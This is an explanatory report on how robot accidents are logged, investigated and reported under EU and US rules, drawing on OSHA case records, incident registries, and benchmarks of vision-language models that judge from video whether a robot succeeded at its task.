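The framework's worked example is a fictional version of the fall in the kitchen. The robot's recorder has no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and asked aloud for help with this. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. No one else was there when the woman fell while reaching for a high cupboard, so they have to rely on her memory for details of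 the fall that a video log could have recorded.

Investigators also need the robot's data, which the manufacturer often controls. Winfield and colleagues propose an investigation team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the site and one of the manufacturer's engineers. In 2020, however, they knew of no specialist body in Britain that could investigate an accident with a social robot. Salvini and colleagues point out that relying on the manufacturer's help is a problem if the manufacturer is a party to a lawsuit. Footage from the owner's camera would reduce investigators' dependence on the manufacturer.

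### What European law requires

The main new duties in the EU come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, a correction changed the date from 14 January.

Annex III of the regulation requires two kinds of logs. Control systems must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale, and this log must cover five years after each upload. Machines with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with some autonomy must also be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and this data must remain available for one year. Both logs are only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's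 requirements.

These duties would help an investigator find out whether someone had changed the safety software before an accident. They don't require video or a record of where people were, and they don't give an injured person the right to see the data.

The European Union's regulation excludes machinery designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which probably includes many of the robot arms in VLM benchmarks. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if certain other product laws cover them. The robot in the kitchen might count as such an appliance, depending on how authorities classify general-purpose home robots.

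The EU's AI Act has stricter logging rules, but they will mostly not apply directly to robots. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules would originally have covered many robots whose safety functions depend on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that in July 2026 by moving the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this frees machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI.

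The European Commission may reintroduce similar duties through the Machinery Regulation, but legal summaries disagree about whether it must. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* states that the Commission "will be able to" add requirements for high-risk AI, while the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as an obligation. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers should not assume that the six-month rule covers their robots, and investigators should not count on those logs existing.

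The AI Act could still apply to a VLM that watches the robot, because the Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that the duties for such stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027. A warehouse that used its video log to assess staff as well as robots would probably have to keep logs of the VLM's operation, even if the Act required no logs from the robots.

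Safety standards could fill some of these gaps. Winfield and colleagues propose listing the lack of data logs as a hazard in BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. But progress on humanoids looks slow. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research lagged in adapting key safety standards.

### What video would add

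A video log would mainly add the surroundings: people, objects and contact with parts of the robot that have no sensors. For the broken glass, the two kinds of record compare as follows:

| Question | Robot's own records | Kitchen camera |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the forearm at 41.2 s? | Precise position from the joint angles | Approximate position, if in view |
| What did the forearm hit? | Unknown, unless the robot identified the glass | Usually visible |
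| Was a child near the table? | Only if the robot detected and saved it | Visible, if in view |
| What had the policy commanded? | Yes, if the controller logs commands | No |
| Was a remote operator in control? | Yes, if the robot records changes of control | Seldom |
| Which software was running? | Yes | No |

The camera is also independent of the robot. A fault in the robot's software may also affect its log, but a camera on the wall will keep recording. The VLM that describes the footage can make its own errors. Salvini and colleagues warn that judges and investigators may trust machine evidence too readily, and that UK law presumes a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. They were writing about robots that explain their own actions, but the concern applies equally to a model's fluent account of a video. Someone wrongly blamed in a log might need to pay an expert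 to challenge it, so access to the original footage is a basic protection.

### The cost to privacy

A log of a robot's joints contains little about the people in a home, but a kitchen camera records meals, arguments, visitors and children, nearly all of it irrelevant to the robot. The VLM's text can make the intrusion worse, because a written log is much easier to search than video. Someone could search it for every evening a particular person came home late.

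In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers footage of identifiable people. Whoever is responsible for the recording needs a legal ground for it, must tell people about it, and may collect and keep only what the stated purpose requires. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which may include a family keeping its own recordings. Manufacturers that receive the footage and employers that film a warehouse can't rely on that exemption.

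Outsiders also request stored footage. Salvini and colleagues recall that in 2017 Amazon refused to give police data from an Echo speaker that belonged to a murder suspect. They ask whether robots that can report what they witness would make people feel safer or become another tool of surveillance. One safeguard comes from aviation, where investigators of major accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. A similar rule for robot footage would make workers more willing to accept cameras, but it would prevent an injured person from using that footage in court.

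Deleting footage quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence that an audit needs. A system could keep video only around the events that the VLM flags, much as a car's recorder saves data around a crash. But if the VLM missed the broken glass, the system would delete the only evidence of the mistake. A safer compromise is to keep all the footage for a short fixed period, long enough for people to notice damage or report an injury, and then delete whatever nobody has asked to preserve. Storing footage locally and blurring faces would reduce the intrusion further, while leaving enough of the body visible to tell a child's elbow from a robot's arm.

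## Which robot incidents must be reported, and to whom?

The family in the kitchen example would not have to tell any authority about the broken glass. Reporting duties mostly fall on companies, usually after a serious injury, a crash or signs of a dangerous defect. None of the main US or EU regimes covers robots as a group, so the same robot can fall under different rules in a warehouse and in a home.

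| Regime | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries: US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Death, admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | Employer | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | Short accounts of injuries and investigations |
| Automated vehicles: US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Crash above a set severity, with the system on at some point in the last 30 seconds | 106 named companies | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month for milder crashes | Data files, updated monthly |
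| Surgical robots and other medical devices: US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Manufacturer; also hospitals, for deaths and serious injuries | 30 days for manufacturers (5 working days if the danger is urgent), 10 working days for hospitals | The MAUDE database |
| Consumer products: US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Information that points to a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | 24 hours | Recalls and consumers' complaints, but few company reports |
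| High-risk AI systems: EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some breaches of rights | Provider of the AI system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread incidents | No routine publication |

### Workplaces and roads

eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, the official text of OSHA's rule, lists only eight items that employers must initially report: the name of the workplace, the location, the time, the type of event, the number of people hurt, their names, a contact person and a brief description. None of these items covers the machine, so a robot appears in the report only if the employer mentions it in the description.

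Many robot injuries also fall below the threshold. A hospital stay just for observation or tests doesn't count. An employer would not have to notify OSHA if a robot arm knocked a worker unconscious and doctors kept the worker overnight only to watch for complications. Admissions more than 24 hours after the accident and deaths more than 30 days after it don't count either.

NHTSA's rules are stricter, but they apply only to companies that the agency names in a standing order. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's May notice, describes the latest version. A company must report a crash within five days if it killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. These criteria apply to automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and to systems that steer and control speed while a driver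 stays alert. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Milder crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if they caused property damage and meet one of three other criteria, such as an expected cost above $1,000.

NHTSA expects 9,574 crash reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours, and publishes them as data files. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes these files, which name the company and vehicle and include the road conditions and a written account of the crash. A company can ask NHTSA to keep the written account confidential. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The order covers motor vehicles, so it probably doesn't apply to sidewalk delivery robots or humanoids.

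### Medical devices, consumer products and EU law

The FDA's rule, Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, comes closest to requiring reports of near misses. If a surgical robot's arm locked during an operation and the surgeon finished safely by hand, the manufacturer would still have to report the fault if a repeat could seriously injure someone. The FDA's public MAUDE database also holds reports on exoskeletons, according to Failure First, a blog that catalogues failures of embodied AI. A fault in an exoskeleton sold for rehabilitation could therefore be reported to the FDA, while a fault in a similar exoskeleton in a warehouse would have to be reported to OSHA only if it put a worker in hospital or worse.

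For a home robot, the most relevant US rule is section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. The duty to report depends on what a company knows about its product, so it can arise before anyone gets hurt. One broken glass would hardly be enough to trigger it, but a hundred complaints about forearms hitting things the robot couldn't sense might, especially if broken glass had cut children. However, the manufacturer would first have to learn of these incidents, and families have no duty to report them.

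Article 73 of the EU AI Act is worded more broadly, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. Like the Act's logging rules, it will probably not apply to robots sold as machinery, but it could apply to a VLM that a warehouse uses to evaluate its workers. From 2 December 2027, the provider of such a VLM might have to report a serious incident in which the VLM's output led to unlawful discrimination. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028.

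*Serious Incident Register*, a template for companies that must comply with the Act, includes an entry for every event the company assessed, even those it decided not to report. This is sensible because repeated near misses may reveal a weakness in the system. An authority could also check the company's decisions about what to report, as well as the reports themselves.

### What one injury record contains

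The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces an OSHA summary from 2019. At 9:15 a.m. on 5 February, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines, and the worker went to hospital. The summary gives no reason for the arm's movement. One guess is that closing the door let the arm start, since an interlock normally stops a machine while its door is open.

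| Question | In the OSHA summary | What a camera inside the machine could have added |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | 9:15 a.m. | The time to a fraction of a second |
| What was the worker doing? | Troubleshooting a laser | The worker's position and movements |
| Was the door closed? | Yes | When it closed, but not whether the interlock worked |
| How did the arm hit the worker? | No details | The arm's path and the moment of contact |
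| Why did the arm move? | No details | Perhaps a colleague at the controls |
| How bad was the injury? | Ruptured intestines | Very little |

A video log would have shown the sequence of events, which is most of what the summary lacks. Explaining the movement would probably have required data from the controller.

In other cases, footage might have settled the main question. The Machine Record's *Employee And Robot Painter Fall From Top Of Water Tower* describes a painting robot that slid off a roof in July 2019, followed by its operator. According to OSHA's account, the man was "apparently" either tethered to the robot or in its path, and clear video would show which. OSHA used the same word in *Employee crushed to death by activated robot*, about a man who died in 1994 while holding the robot's controls. He had "apparently" activated it as he bent over a wheel.

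Footage would have been much less useful in a case from May 2019. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes an accident with an automated guided vehicle, a driverless cart that moves pallets. Someone had changed the cart's software so that it treated an area it used to avoid as free. The cart put a pallet of tiles there and pinned a woman who was labelling other pallets. A colleague pressed the emergency stop, but the stop failed. A camera could have recorded the pallet, the woman and the colleague pressing the button, but not the software change. A VLM working from that footage might have attributed the accident to the cart not responding to a person, or to the colleague not pressing the button properly.

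Two official accounts can also disagree. An OSHA investigation summary, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*, describes a worker who entered a robot's cell in June 2017 to adjust guide rails. The robot started a cycle and pinned him against a conveyor, puncturing his chest. RecallCheck, a website that copies OSHA data, has what seems to be the employer's report of the same accident. In that report, the robot hit him from behind and bent him over the machine, and a fixed handle pierced his chest. The second report is much more useful to anyone redesigning the machine because it identifies the handle.

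### Counting robot injuries

*Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* reports 41 deaths in 26 years, found by searching the national census of workplace deaths for robot-related keywords. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

The total depends heavily on the search. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 cases under the keyword "robot" from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them fatal. Only 11 of the 20 titles mention a robot, and the others include a death from natural causes and a finger lost while removing a tyre. The list omits the accidents involving the arm that ruptured a worker's intestines and the painting robot on the water tower, although both fall within its dates, presumably because OSHA staff gave them other keywords.

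Searching by type of machine can also miss robot incidents. In RecallCheck's *Hwashin America Corporation*, a robotic arm fractured and dislocated the hip of a worker who was cleaning a welding tip in 2017, but the injury's source is coded as "welding machinery". In RecallCheck's *Eldorado Artesian Springs, Inc*, a robot pinned a worker to a wall in 2024 during an attempt to clear a bottle jam, and the robot is listed as "stacking machinery". A researcher would have to read the narratives to find either incident, which a language model could reasonably do without video.

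The causes are more consistent than the counts. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the early deaths. In 1979, a transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams, a Ford worker, while he was fetching parts by hand from its storage rack, and half an hour passed before anyone found his body. In 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence in Japan to repair a robot, and its arm crushed him. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in 2018 that followed much the same pattern. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor, asked the operator to restart the robots and watched two normal cycles from inside the cell. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's space, and the robot came down on the worker's head.

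That account is unusually clear. Of the eight OSHA accidents described here, only the 2018 death and the software change have a definite explanation for the machine's movement. The eight cases were chosen for their interest, so they can't be used to estimate a percentage, but they suggest that narratives often lack detail. This matters less for prevention than it might seem, because a fence that reliably stops the robot protects people whatever made it move.

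### What nobody has to report

Companies rarely have to report near misses or failures that hurt nobody. In its May notice, NHTSA rejected requests to collect reports of near misses and successful automatic interventions, because this would add to companies' work. Some limit is necessary. *AI Incident Collection*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs as an example of an incident too minor to report. But nobody has to report a robot that misses a child's head by a centimetre either, unless the manufacturer learns of it and concludes that the product is dangerous.

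Even an injury may not have to be reported under any of these rules. *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026) describes the humanoid that kicked a child during a show in China. If this had happened in the United States, OSHA's rule would not have applied, because the child was not an employee, and neither would NHTSA's. The manufacturer might have had to tell the CPSC, but only if the humanoid counted as a consumer product and the kick suggested a defect or an unreasonable risk. If engineers said the robot had worked as intended, the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

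In an Arizona lawsuit, a parking attendant alleges that a Starship Technologies delivery robot knocked her down at work in autumn 2023 (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). Her employer would have had to report the injury to OSHA only if she had needed admission to hospital or suffered something worse. Starship had no duty to report it under that rule. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also mentions a cyclist in New Jersey who plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a robot allegedly hit him. Whether anyone had to report that collision depends on whether the robot was a motor vehicle and whether NHTSA's order named its maker or operator.

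The other large gap is that the injury databases don't include hours of operation, so readers can't tell whether ten injuries happened in 1,000 hours, which would be alarming, or in a hundred million, which would be impressive. NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles or the distance they travel, and in May it declined to start.

Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics' humanoids have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but doesn't give the number of injuries or near misses. Even if there were no serious injuries in 65,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one per 21,700 hours, or roughly one for every eleven years of full-time work. This follows from the rule that when an event hasn't happened in *n* hours, the highest rate consistent with the data, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Agility's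 earlier models also had to work behind barriers, whereas its new one will work next to people, so the past hours are weak evidence of the new model's risk.

### Voluntary registries

Several public registries try to fill the gaps, each with its own rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the rules of one of the best known. The database accepts publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, without deciding whether they are true. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They also exclude "ordinary friction", which probably includes incidents such as a broken drinking glass.

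The definition of near harm is narrower than an auditor would want. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power, the event counts. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. This exclusion makes sense for a public database, but a safety engineer would want to know about both cases, because a safeguard that has to stop the robot every day will eventually fail.

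Some worrying reports describe no specific event. After a backlog built up in the database's review queue, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category for these reports called "issues", meaning risks of harm that hasn't yet happened.

The Machine Record covers only commercial physical robots. It accepts cases supported by one document from a regulator or court, or by news coverage on two independent websites, and it prints companies' responses unedited. Its case numbers have passed 950, while *Failure First* catalogued 38 incidents from 2000 to 2026. The difference comes mostly from what each project looks for and accepts, so neither number measures how dangerous robots are.

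The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that relies partly on AI to classify events. Its entry *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) concerns a humanoid robot that thrashed about during testing. According to the AI-generated explanation, the robot endangered workers and therefore met the criterion of "injury or harm to persons". But danger is not injury, and a VLM that confused the two in an audit log could record a near miss as an accident. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns users to expect errors and omissions.

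All these registries depend on someone making the event public. Companies occasionally do this themselves. Knightscope, for example, issued a report after one of its security robots collided with a toddler in 2016. The AI Incident Database cites that report as an example of a response that was useful but could have been better. Companies have little reason to publicize an event that no outsider saw.

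### Would automated logs help?

The best argument for automated logs is that serious accidents often have precursors. David Michaels, who headed OSHA when it introduced its 24-hour rule in 2015, wrote that when the agency investigated a death, it too often found earlier serious injuries at the same workplace that nobody had heeded as warnings. A video log could provide warnings before the first injury. Many of the deaths described above began when a person entered the space of a robot that could still move, and cameras can usually record such entries. A factory that counted them every week would know which cell to fix first.

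Logs could also reveal events that companies never hear about. NHTSA warns that a carmaker may not learn of a crash involving driver assistance unless the owner gets in touch, because many privately owned cars send back little data. Home robots are likely to have the same problem.

NHTSA concludes that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. If newspapers or customers compared robot makers by their number of reported incidents, the one with the most thorough log could look the most dangerous. Dividing by hours of operation would only partly correct for this, since the companies would still differ in what share of their incidents they noticed.

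The volume of reports is another objection. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, the 990 false alarms in the earlier worked example would take almost 2,000 hours to write up. A company could not safely ignore doubtful entries, because under NHTSA's order the deadline runs from the moment it has information about a crash "from any internal or external source and in any form", whether or not it has verified it. A VLM's log entry would probably count as such information. A hallucinated collision with a pedestrian could therefore start a five-day deadline, and a company could miss the deadline for a real collision if nobody read the log in time.

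Recording also creates legal risks. The Star's *Two class-action lawsuits filed against food delivery robot companies* (2026) reports on October lawsuits alleging that delivery robots in Chicago collect information about people in violation of their biometric privacy. An injured person's lawyer can ask a court for a company's logs, including records of every near miss that the company knew about and did nothing to fix, so a cautious legal department might well prefer not to keep them.

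But records can also help the company that keeps them. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* describes an accident in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. The robot crossed on a red light, a bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were hurt. The transport company alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived. Starship replied that its data showed the robot had been moved to a safe spot beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes. Without a record, Starship could only have denied the allegation. Even an accurate log can omit important facts, though. A VLM watching from the robot's camera might report a minor bump but not the people who fell inside the bus, because it couldn't see them.

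Most of these objections apply to sending raw log entries to an authority, which would be a bad idea. A company could instead have a person promptly check any entry that suggests a reportable injury or crash, report those that are confirmed or still uncertain, and keep near misses for its own engineers. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. Companies could report near misses voluntarily, ideally as totals alongside hours of operation and with some protection against their use in court. Companies are unlikely to volunteer much without that protection, but it would need limits so that they couldn't hide evidence of an injury by labelling it a near miss.

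NHTSA has responded to requests for more data by saying that it can ask for details when it investigates, but this works only if the details still exist. The Arizona suit became news in July 2026, nearly three years after the alleged collision, and a company that deletes footage after a month would have had none left by then. In the same May notice, NHTSA also rejected calls for independent verification and cryptographic audit ledgers, on the grounds that design standards are outside the scope of a reporting order. So even in the US regime with the most detailed public data on automated machines, NHTSA relies at first on the company's own account.

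## Can a model tell from video whether a robot did its task?

A model can often tell from video whether a robot did its task, but someone still has to check. On footage from many different robots and laboratories, the best general-purpose models judge a little over three-quarters of attempts correctly. Their accuracy exceeds 90% on some kinds of footage and is little better than guessing on others. Task success is the simplest fact an audit log can record, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than any other.

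### The widest test

The widest test is FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues released in September 2026. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two with simulated ones. The model receives the robot's instruction and a recording of the attempt, and answers whether the robot succeeded. Models that can't take video receive 32 evenly spaced frames instead.

About 75% of the 1,176 failures happened naturally, while a policy or a person steering the robot was trying to do the task. In most of the others, someone made the mistake on purpose or created it afterwards, for example by editing a successful recording. Natural failures are a fairer test because they can be subtle, as when a peg stops just short of going in.

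The labels come from whoever collected the footage. The FailBench team checked about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous. The rest probably include a few wrong labels, which would make the models look slightly worse than they are. But the team also left out attempts with doubtful outcomes from several sources, such as tasks the robot had nearly finished, which makes the test easier than real work.

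The scores below are balanced accuracies, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General-purpose | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General-purpose | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General-purpose | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General-purpose | 0.65 |
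| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Trained for robot work | 0.61 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Trained for robot work | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General-purpose | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 |

These averages hide large differences between kinds of footage, as a selection of the two best models' scores shows:

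| Footage | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged mistakes with a low-cost arm | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A policy moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| A policy picking, placing and pushing objects on a table | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Various policies on one robot design at several laboratories | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| People steering several types of robot through many tasks | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| People steering an arm to assemble small parts | 0.60 | 0.58 |

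Neither model is better everywhere, so an auditor shouldn't choose one from the overall average. Some of the differences could also easily change. The bin footage includes only 13 successes, so a different verdict on one of them would move the score by almost four points.

The footage closest to the kitchen example shows 30 staged household failures from the REFLECT project. Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of them in one run and 17 in another, which used settings meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. The same model can give different results on the same footage, which is a good reason for an audit log to record the model's version and settings.

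### Why contact is hard to judge

The lowest scores came from the assembly footage, in which an arm inserts, twists and pulls small parts on a standard test board. No model exceeded 0.60 in the main test, and the thirteen models averaged 0.52. Extra runs with other settings or altered images reached 0.61 to 0.65, which is still poor.

One likely reason is that the visual evidence is small. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that in an image framed to show the whole workspace, a few dozen pixels may be all that shows whether a peg is fully inserted or a gripper has closed. The models may also not know what a correctly seated part looks like on that particular board.

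The team then reviewed some of the errors by hand, mostly those of Gemma-4-31B-it. The models usually noticed when a robot picked up the wrong object, because the video shows which object moved. They usually missed it when the gripper closed on nothing or the object slipped. In one attempt, a robot was supposed to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes seemed to be in its grasp, but the other two cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded.

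This is an impression, because nobody counted how often each kind of error occurred. It fits the assembly scores, though, and it matters because many questions after an accident are about contact. A model has a fair chance of noticing that a glass fell, since the glass moves a long way. It may be less likely to notice a robot's arm pressing against a child's hand, since little in the image might move.

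Touch or sound might help. Four of the sources recorded force or audio, but FailBench gives the models only images and the instruction, so its scores can't show how much the extra data would add.

### Do models assume that the robot succeeded?

Navasardyan and colleagues think models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is unclear. They found cases in Gemma's written reasoning where the model correctly identified the doubtful point but still judged the attempt a success. Its reasoning about one failed attempt to stack objects ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another attempt, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma considered whether the toy was inside the drawer or just in front of it, but never resolved the question.

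Such a bias would be serious in an audit because it would hide failures. But the evidence is weak, since it comes from an informal reading of a small share of the errors, mostly by one model.

Other results suggest that the bias can run either way. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, made failures by pairing recordings of successful attempts with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts a red one. Their published scores make it possible to work out how often two general models wrongly accepted a failure or rejected a success, using one outside camera:

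| Model and footage | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, simulated robot | 57 of 97 | 8 of 106 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, real robot | 14 of 138 | 72 of 138 |
| GPT-4o, real robot | 3 of 138 | 122 of 138 |

Qwen accepted most of the failures in simulation, but on real footage it rejected about half of the successes. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything there. These are older models and the failures are artificial, but Qwen's reversal is large enough to matter. An auditor should measure both kinds of error on footage from the robot being audited, because correcting one bias could worsen the other.

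### Longer reasoning, cropping and voting

Gemma's reasoning was longer for its wrong answers than for its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't fix the errors. The difference does show that the model wasn't simply cutting its reasoning short on hard attempts. But difficult footage probably causes both the long reasoning and the mistakes, so we can't tell from these averages what would happen if the model reasoned for longer about the same attempt.

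A more direct comparison found that written reasoning helped slightly. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cross-Environment Failure Reasoning Data for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, trained versions of one detector with and without it. Accuracy at judging completed actions was 0.83 with reasoning and 0.80 without, but each answer took 4.3 seconds instead of 0.68.

Cropping the image also helped a little. In the FailBench team's method, a model is given four frames and the instruction, but not the right answer, and draws a box around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. A program then crops the footage from fixed cameras to that box, and the same model or a second one judges the result.

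With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised the average score by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was largest, at almost 11 points, on one of the simulated sources, where the decisive object was small and the view was wide. The score fell by more than four points on the bin footage. It rose only about two points on assembly, so removing the background doesn't solve the contact problem.

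An auditor should use such a crop only to judge whether the robot succeeded. In the kitchen, the box would probably surround the plate and the sink, so the crop could leave out the broken glass.

The team also tried a majority vote among the three strongest models. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best of them alone in that test, and cost about three times as much. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. The models often make different mistakes, and all three were wrong on only 134 attempts, or 6% of the benchmark, but a majority vote fails whenever two of the three are wrong.

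### Specialised failure detectors

Several research teams have reported that models trained on robot failures do better than general ones. The teams usually created the failures themselves, because recordings of real ones are scarce.

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) introduces a program that makes successful robot attempts in a simulator fail in one of seven ways. The robot might leave its gripper open, loosen its grip while carrying an object, or perform the steps in the wrong order. The program produced 49,000 training examples, each pairing images with a question about whether a step had succeeded and why.

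Pacaud and colleagues used similar methods in a simulator for their detector, Guardian, and added footage of a real robot. They couldn't change what the real robot had done, so they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one, which made it look as if the robot had done nothing. Grislain and colleagues trained their detector, I-FailSense, on the mismatched instructions described above.

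*RoboFAC* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on simulated failures to detect a failure, explain what went wrong and suggest corrections. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ARMOR, which revises its verdict and explanation over several rounds and keeps the version with the least uncertainty. The paper tested ARMOR in simulation and on footage from real warehouses.

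The table sets a favourable result for each detector beside a harder one. The FailBench figures are balanced accuracies. The others are plain accuracies.

| Detector | Favourable test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.70 on new tasks in the same simulator | 0.64 on a real arm |
| Guardian | 0.85 on edited footage of the kind it trained on (FailBench) | 0.60 on average across 11 other FailBench sources |
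| I-FailSense | 0.91 in simulation | 0.56 to 0.62 on real footage |
| RoboFAC | 0.81 on its own real footage, four-fifths of it failures | 0.51 across FailBench |
| ARMOR | 0.92 and 0.99 in two simulators | 0.73 on each of two sets of warehouse footage |

ARMOR's result is the most encouraging for real work because ARMOR beat the general models in the same test. The best of those, Claude 3.7 with three worked examples, scored 0.65 on both sets of warehouse footage. But ARMOR had trained on warehouse footage, Claude 3.7 is now an old model, and a detector that is wrong about one attempt in four still needs supervision. Qi and colleagues warn against relying on ARMOR too heavily where safety is at stake, and recommend using it alongside rigorous monitoring and human oversight.

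### Why specialists lose elsewhere

FailBench includes the base models of five of the detectors, so it can separate the effect of specialised training from the effect of using a small model. All five detectors scored lower than their base models. Guardian and I-FailSense (tested as FailSense-Calvin-3B) scored lower by 0.003 or less, which is effectively a tie. RoboFAC scored 0.04 lower, RoboReward 0.06 lower and ViFailback 0.09 lower.

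Guardian's training improved its results on a narrow range of footage but lowered its average on the rest, which its tied overall score doesn't show. It did much better than its starting model on the two FailBench sources that its own developers had built. On the other eleven, it averaged 0.596, compared with 0.639 for the starting model.

Artificial failures may explain part of this. If a program makes every failure in the same few ways, a model can learn to recognise those patterns instead of failure itself. AHA scored a perfect 1.00 in a second simulator, where the same program had made the failures, but 0.64 on a real arm. Guardian's training set has an obvious shortcut of this kind. Some of its failures have identical first and last images, which would hardly ever happen if a real robot dropped a cup.

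An uneven mix of failures and successes can also teach a model to favour one answer. Lu and colleagues collected 8,960 failed attempts and 1,160 successful ones in simulation for RoboFAC. Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC on 30 failures and 30 successes from Lu and colleagues' real footage. It labelled all 30 failures correctly, but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures. The accuracy of 0.81 in the table is only slightly above the 0.80 that a model would score on the full set of real footage by always answering "failure".

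RoboFAC's best-known result is a score of 79.1 on its own benchmark, compared with 57.4 for GPT-4o. That score averages results on eight kinds of question, including what the task was and how the robot should recover, so it is weak evidence of how well the model judges success. I-FailSense caught 89% of failures in a test modelled on AHA's, but that test included no successful attempts.

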